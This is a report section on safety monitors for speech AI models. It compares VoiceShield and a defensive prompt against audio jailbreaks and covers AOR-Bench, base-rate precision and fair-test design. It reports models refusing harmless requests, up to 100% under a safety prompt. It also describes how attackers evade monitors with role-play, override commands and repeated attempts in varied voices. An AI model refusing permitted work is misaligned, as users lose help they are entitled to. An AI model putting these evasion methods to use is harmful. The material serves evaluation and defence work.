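A developer can reduce the risk to callers' privacy by calculating the signal quality and risk scores during the call and storing them without the audio. The service can then keep recordings only for the alarms and the sampled turns, restrict who can listen to them and delete them after review. Disguising the voice would protect the speaker further, but it might remove the accent or hoarseness that caused the mistake. Keeping only the transcript could also hide the mistake, because a reviewer who read "my bank account" could not tell that the caller had said "my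 ex's bank account".

It is hardest to check whether a monitor protects people with different accents equally well. On live calls, this requires estimating each caller's accent, which can reveal ethnic origin, another category that EU law specially protects. Recordings of paid volunteers who consent and describe their own speech are better for this comparison, although the volunteers will probably sound less hurried and upset than real callers.

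## What monitoring catches, wrongly blocks and costs

A monitor that blocks more harmful requests usually blocks more harmless ones too. In May 2026, Feng and colleagues at National Taiwan University measured both effects for two defences, using the same recordings and the same ten open models.

### Two defences on ten models

The test used a speech synthesiser to read aloud 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a text benchmark. The models included Qwen3-Omni, Phi-4, Audio Flamingo 3 and two versions of Voxtral.

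The first defence was VoiceShield, the small sound classifier built on Whisper's encoder. When it flagged a recording, the system returned a fixed refusal without running the model. The second was a defensive prompt, a written instruction that the model received with every recording. It instructed the model to refuse briefly if the speaker wanted usable help with something harmful, and to answer harmless requests normally, including educational or fictional ones on sensitive subjects.

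Feng and colleagues tested the harmful requests as written and in five kinds of attack. In three of these, a language model reworded the request before the synthesiser read it. In the other two, the researchers made 20 versions of each recording and counted the attack as successful if any version drew an unsafe answer. One varied the speaker's language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speed, while the other kept the original voice and edited the sound, for example by changing the pitch or adding noise, echo or compression.

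| Harmful requests answered unsafely | No defence (%) | VoiceShield (%) | Defensive prompt (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain request | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| With commands to ignore the rules | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Framed as role-play | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Hidden among harmless tasks | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| Up to 20 voices and languages | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| Up to 20 sound edits | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
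| Average | 24.5 | 16.5 | 6.4 |
| **Harmless requests refused** | **17.1** | **30.7** | **46.1** |

The defensive prompt cut the average attack success rate by about three quarters, but the models then refused nearly half of the harmless requests. Ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals, because some of the test requests touch on sensitive subjects, such as one for a story whose main character uses heroin. But the prompt had told the models to answer requests like that.

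The prompt cut the success of single attempts by more than random refusals would have. Refusing a random 35% of the requests that the models would otherwise have answered would have produced the same benign refusal rate as the prompt and cut the success of single attempts by about 35%. The prompt cut it by at least 43% for every type of single attempt in the table.

The prompt's effect varied widely between models. MiDashengLM's refusals of harmless requests rose only from 5% to 14%, while the average success rate of attacks on it fell from 32.0% to 10.7%. Voxtral Small went from refusing 1% of harmless requests to refusing 51%, and attacks that hid harmful requests among harmless tasks succeeded 50% of the time, up from 39%. Developers therefore can't assume that a prompt that works well on one model will work on another.

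A language model judged all the answers, and its verdicts on a sample agreed well with those of four graduate students (Cohen's kappa was 0.86 for unsafe answers and 0.81 for refusals). The benign refusal rate measures only whether a model refused, so a vague or useless answer to a harmless request counts as a success.

### Why VoiceShield did so much worse than in its own test

Ranjan and colleagues reported that VoiceShield caught 293 of 300 malicious clips and wrongly flagged one of 647 safe ones. It did far worse in the Taiwanese test, and we can roughly estimate the difference from the published figures.

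Of the 200 plain requests, 87 drew a refusal for all ten models when VoiceShield was running, and VoiceShield itself had blocked 46% of those, or about 40. Adding VoiceShield raised the number of harmless requests refused by 9 to 17, depending on the model. It therefore probably blocked about 15 harmless requests and 25 harmful ones:

| | Ranjan and colleagues' test | Feng and colleagues' test (estimated) |
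|---|---:|---:|
| Recall | 97.7% | about 25% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.15% | about 15% |

The two tests define "harmful" differently, which is part of the explanation. Ranjan and colleagues trained VoiceShield on attacks against voice agents, while JailbreakBench covers other kinds of harm, such as writing a defamatory article. The one attack that resembled VoiceShield's training data was commands to ignore the rules, and VoiceShield cut their success rate from 17.6% to 0.4%.

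The harmless clips differed too. VoiceShield's safe examples include "Set a timer for 10 minutes" and "Tell me a joke", which few classifiers would mistake for an attack. The one safe clip it wrongly flagged had overlapping speech and a speaker with a non-native accent. One clip isn't enough to show that VoiceShield treats accents unequally, but the rest of the test can't rule it out because Ranjan and colleagues did not document the accents in their data.

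Changing the threshold would not have closed a gap this large. In Ranjan and colleagues' test, lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 reduced missed attacks from 2.0% to 1.6% but raised false alarms from 0.15% to 0.45%. The test used studio recordings in English, so a developer would have to measure the trade-off again on the service's own calls.

### Why repeated attempts matter

An attacker whose request fails can try again in another voice. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is:

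1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97²⁰). A tester who tried each request once would report an attack success rate of only 3%.

Real attempts are not fully independent. Plain requests succeeded 7.1% of the time on average. At that rate, 20 independent attempts would have a 77% chance of at least one success, well above the 45.8% that Feng and colleagues measured with different voices and languages. Some requests may be so clearly harmful that a model refuses them in any voice. The versions in other voices and languages may also have succeeded less often than the plain requests.

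Testing each request only once can still miss many unsafe answers. Qwen3-Omni gave no unsafe answers to the 100 plain requests, but 24 of them drew one in at least one of the 20 voices. When the researchers edited the sound instead, only one request did.

Language probably explains some of the difference, because 86% of the voice versions were machine translations into one of nine languages other than English. Ranjan and colleagues warn that VoiceShield, which they trained only on English, will not work reliably in other languages. That may be why it barely reduced this attack's success rate. But the edited recordings were all in English, and VoiceShield cut their success rate only from 22.3% to 18.9%.

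A monitor has to be very good to withstand repeated attempts. If it independently stops 90% of them, it lowers a 3% chance of success per attempt to 0.3%, and the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts falls from 46% to about 6%. If it stops half, that chance is still 26%. An attacker who finds a voice that the monitor consistently misses can also reuse it for later requests.

### The cost in time

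Repeated attempts slow the attacker down. Preparing and testing 20 voices took an average of 75 seconds per request on the researchers' computers, including 43 seconds to synthesise the speech. Role-play took 12 seconds and a single attempt, and it worked 37.6% of the time when there was no defence, so it may be the more practical threat.

VoiceShield added 0.136 seconds to each request, but the average time for requests that all ten models refused fell from 2.79 to 1.96 seconds because blocked requests never reached the model. For requests that all ten answered, the average rose from 6.35 to 6.57 seconds. These times include grading the answer, which users would not wait for. They also cover complete text answers, so they are a poor estimate of how long a voice assistant would pause before speaking.

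Answers took an average of 4.45 seconds with the defensive prompt, which was faster than without a defence. However, this average covers only the two requests that all ten models still answered, while the average without a defence covers 23. Most of the apparent speedup could come from the difference in requests and from shorter answers.

Feng and colleagues compared two defences on open models under controlled conditions. They did not test natural recordings, commercial systems or full-duplex models. Commercial systems may have several layers of protection, and an attacker can interrupt during a live conversation, so the results can't be used to estimate how often attacks succeed against ChatGPT or a bank's telephone agent.

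### Harmless speech that sounds harmful

The harmless requests from JailbreakBench can be recognized as harmless from their words alone. *AOR-Bench*, from June 2026, tests a harder case, in which speech sounds harmful by itself but the background shows that it is not.

The researchers, at Pennsylvania State University, wrote scripts for 50 scenes in agriculture, cooking, emergencies, games, shows and sports. They made the scenes with OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 and kept only the soundtracks, which they found richer than background sound generated directly. Gemini 3 described each soundtrack and suggested lines that would sound harmful without that soundtrack. Four language models then checked that each line was harmless in its setting. Ten lines for each scene gave 500 recordings, which the researchers expanded to 3,000 by varying the speaker's gender, emotion and speed.

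Three people checked 50 of the recordings. They judged 92.0% of the lines harmful when they heard only the speech, and 95.3% of the recordings harmless when they also heard the background.

All 12 models tested refused some of the harmless recordings, 37% on average. The table shows six of the models. The figures for speech alone are calculated from the benchmark's combined score, the harmonic mean of the share of harmful speech refused and the share of harmless recordings answered.

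| Model | Refused speech alone (%) | Refused with harmless background (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83 | 66 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 69 | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56 | 44 |
| GPT-Audio | 42 | 43 |
| Kimi-Audio | 90 | 30 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 83 | 18 |

The background barely changed how often GPT-Audio refused. Kimi-Audio and Qwen2-Audio refused far less often with it, which gave them the two best combined scores. They may have recognized the setting, but the background could also have interfered with how they processed the request or masked some of the words. The human checkers found the speech easy to understand, but the models may not have. A tester could separate these explanations by playing the same lines over a background that doesn't make them harmless, such as traffic. If refusals fell just as much, the setting would not explain the drop.

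There is better evidence that many models fail to use what they hear. Adding a written description of the background lowered every model's average refusal rate on harmless recordings. Telling models to work through the background, the words and the likely intent before answering also reduced refusals, from 43.0% to 18.0% for GPT-Audio and from 43.2% to 20.6% for MiMo-V2-Omni.

But the results for this prompt cover only harmless recordings, and an attacker could exploit a model that relies on background sound by playing a cookery programme behind a dangerous question. The researchers acknowledge that their methods may not keep a model safe on harmful requests. When they instead shifted the models' internal states away from refusal, the models refused both harmful speech and harmless recordings less often.

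A prompt that stressed safety had the opposite effect, raising the refusal rate for harmless recordings to as much as 100%. This fits the results of the defensive prompt in Taiwan. A general instruction to be careful can make a model refuse more requests of every kind, including those the instruction explicitly allows.

### When harmful requests are rare

Half of the requests in the Taiwanese test were harmful. In a real service the share is likely to be tiny, which lowers a monitor's precision. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%:

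- true alarms: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- false alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are right, so the monitor's precision is 0.94%. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula, where p is the share of conversations that are harmful:

precision = p × recall / [p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate]

Better recall would hardly improve precision, which would still be below 1% even if the monitor caught all 100 harmful conversations. For half of its alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one harmless conversation in 10,500.

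Reviewers who spent three minutes on each alarm would need about 505 hours to find the 95 harmful conversations. They may also start to dismiss real alarms, because 99 in every 100 are false. A precision of 1% could be acceptable if an alarm only makes the agent ask a short question, but not if it makes the agent hang up or close an account.

VoiceShield's own figures look much better, but they would still give about 98 true alarms and 1,500 false ones, a precision of 6%. The estimated rates from the Taiwanese test would give 25 true alarms and about 150,000 false ones. The Taiwanese test overstates the false alarms, since most callers don't ask about sensitive subjects, but it shows how much the result depends on which harmless requests a tester chooses.

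*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found the same problem with real detectors, which look for signs that an attacker has taken control of a text agent. One detector would score a random attack above a random harmless case 88% of the time. With a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it still raised 12.2 false alarms for each true one when 2% of cases were attacks. When 0.1% were attacks, its precision (the share of alarms that were correct) was 0.4%. Precision also depended on how closely the harmless cases resembled attacks.

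*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors, calls it the base-rate fallacy when people see a detector's high accuracy and forget how rare the event is. Even at an assumed rate of 8% bad cases, none of the models tested caught three quarters of them with at least 70% precision.

### What a second stage changes

A developer can reduce false alarms by sending every alarm to a second, more careful monitor and acting only if both agree. As with AudioGuard's combined rules, recalls and false-alarm rates both multiply if the two make independent mistakes. Suppose the second monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%:

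| | True alarms | False alarms | Precision (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First monitor alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9 |
| Both monitors must agree | 85.5 | 200 | 30 |

The second monitor cuts review time from 505 hours to 14, but the service misses nine or ten more of the 100 harmful conversations. The second monitor can be slow and expensive because it checks only about 1% of conversations.

The gain shrinks quickly if the same speech causes errors in both monitors. If the second monitor repeats just a tenth of the first one's false alarms and classifies the rest independently, about 1,180 false alarms remain and precision falls from 30% to 7%. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes two prompts to the same model as "one detector with extra latency". A transcript monitor and a second text classifier could have the same problem if both read the same faulty transcript.

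The second monitor can instead flag requests that the first one passed, which *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) calls screening. In one of the paper's tests, on images and text, screening raised recall from 88.0% to 92.3% and the false-alarm rate from 2.6% to 4.3%. In the million conversations, screening would catch about four more harmful ones and add 17,000 false alarms. It makes sense when a miss would be disastrous or when harmful requests are common.

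Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes the two-stage design Anthropic uses for its text models. A probe that needs little computation reads Claude's internal activations on all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% across conversations in real traffic. Very low refusal rates are therefore achievable in a large text service, but noise or transcription errors could make them harder to reach with speech.

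### What a fair test needs

A test first has to define what the monitor should stop, as the gap between VoiceShield's two results shows. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, argues that clear problem statements and evaluations would speed up progress on safeguards. For a voice monitor, a fair test would then need to meet six conditions:

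- **Natural voices.** People should make the requests aloud in their own words.
- **Several noise levels.** Testers should play the same requests at several signal-to-noise ratios and report each result, so that a developer can see where the monitor starts to fail.
- **Results by speaker group.** Recall and false alarms should be separate for each accent, age group and speech impairment, with several speakers in each.
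- **Repeated attempts.** The report should give the success rate after one attempt and after many.
- **Harmless controls.** These should include ordinary requests and ones that sound harmful, with separate results, because the first kind shows how often most users will meet a false alarm and the second shows who will meet them most.
- **An informed attacker.** Someone who knows how the monitor works should try to defeat the complete system.

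Each published test meets some of these conditions. The table covers the two main tests of dedicated audio monitors, along with the Taiwanese comparison and AOR-Bench, which tested models rather than monitors.

| Condition | Ranjan and colleagues (VoiceShield) | Kang and colleagues (AudioGuard) | Feng and colleagues | *AOR-Bench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural voices | Actors reading scripts | Mostly synthetic or cloned | No | No |
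| Several noise levels | No | One, unspecified | Varied, but results combined | No |
| Results by speaker group | No | By language | No | By gender |
| Repeated attempts | No | No | Yes | No |
| Harmless controls | Easy ones | Yes, including hard ones | Yes | Yes, all hard |
| Informed attacker | No | No | No | No |

Kang and colleagues tested AudioGuard on harmless clips that were harder than VoiceShield's, but they reported the results as accuracy, which can't be converted into the number of false alarms a service would see.

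None of the four tests had an informed attacker. Jin and colleagues' test of ALMGuard did, but it left out benign refusals.

The test sets are also too small to show that false alarms are very rare. VoiceShield's one false alarm in 647 clips is compatible with a true rate of more than 0.8%, which would mean over 8,000 false alarms in a million conversations. A tester would need about 30,000 harmless recordings with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, and as many again for each group of speakers the claim is meant to cover. Recording that many people making requests would be expensive, but a company with a live service could run a new monitor silently on ordinary calls, with the callers' consent, and have people check its alarms before letting it block anyone.
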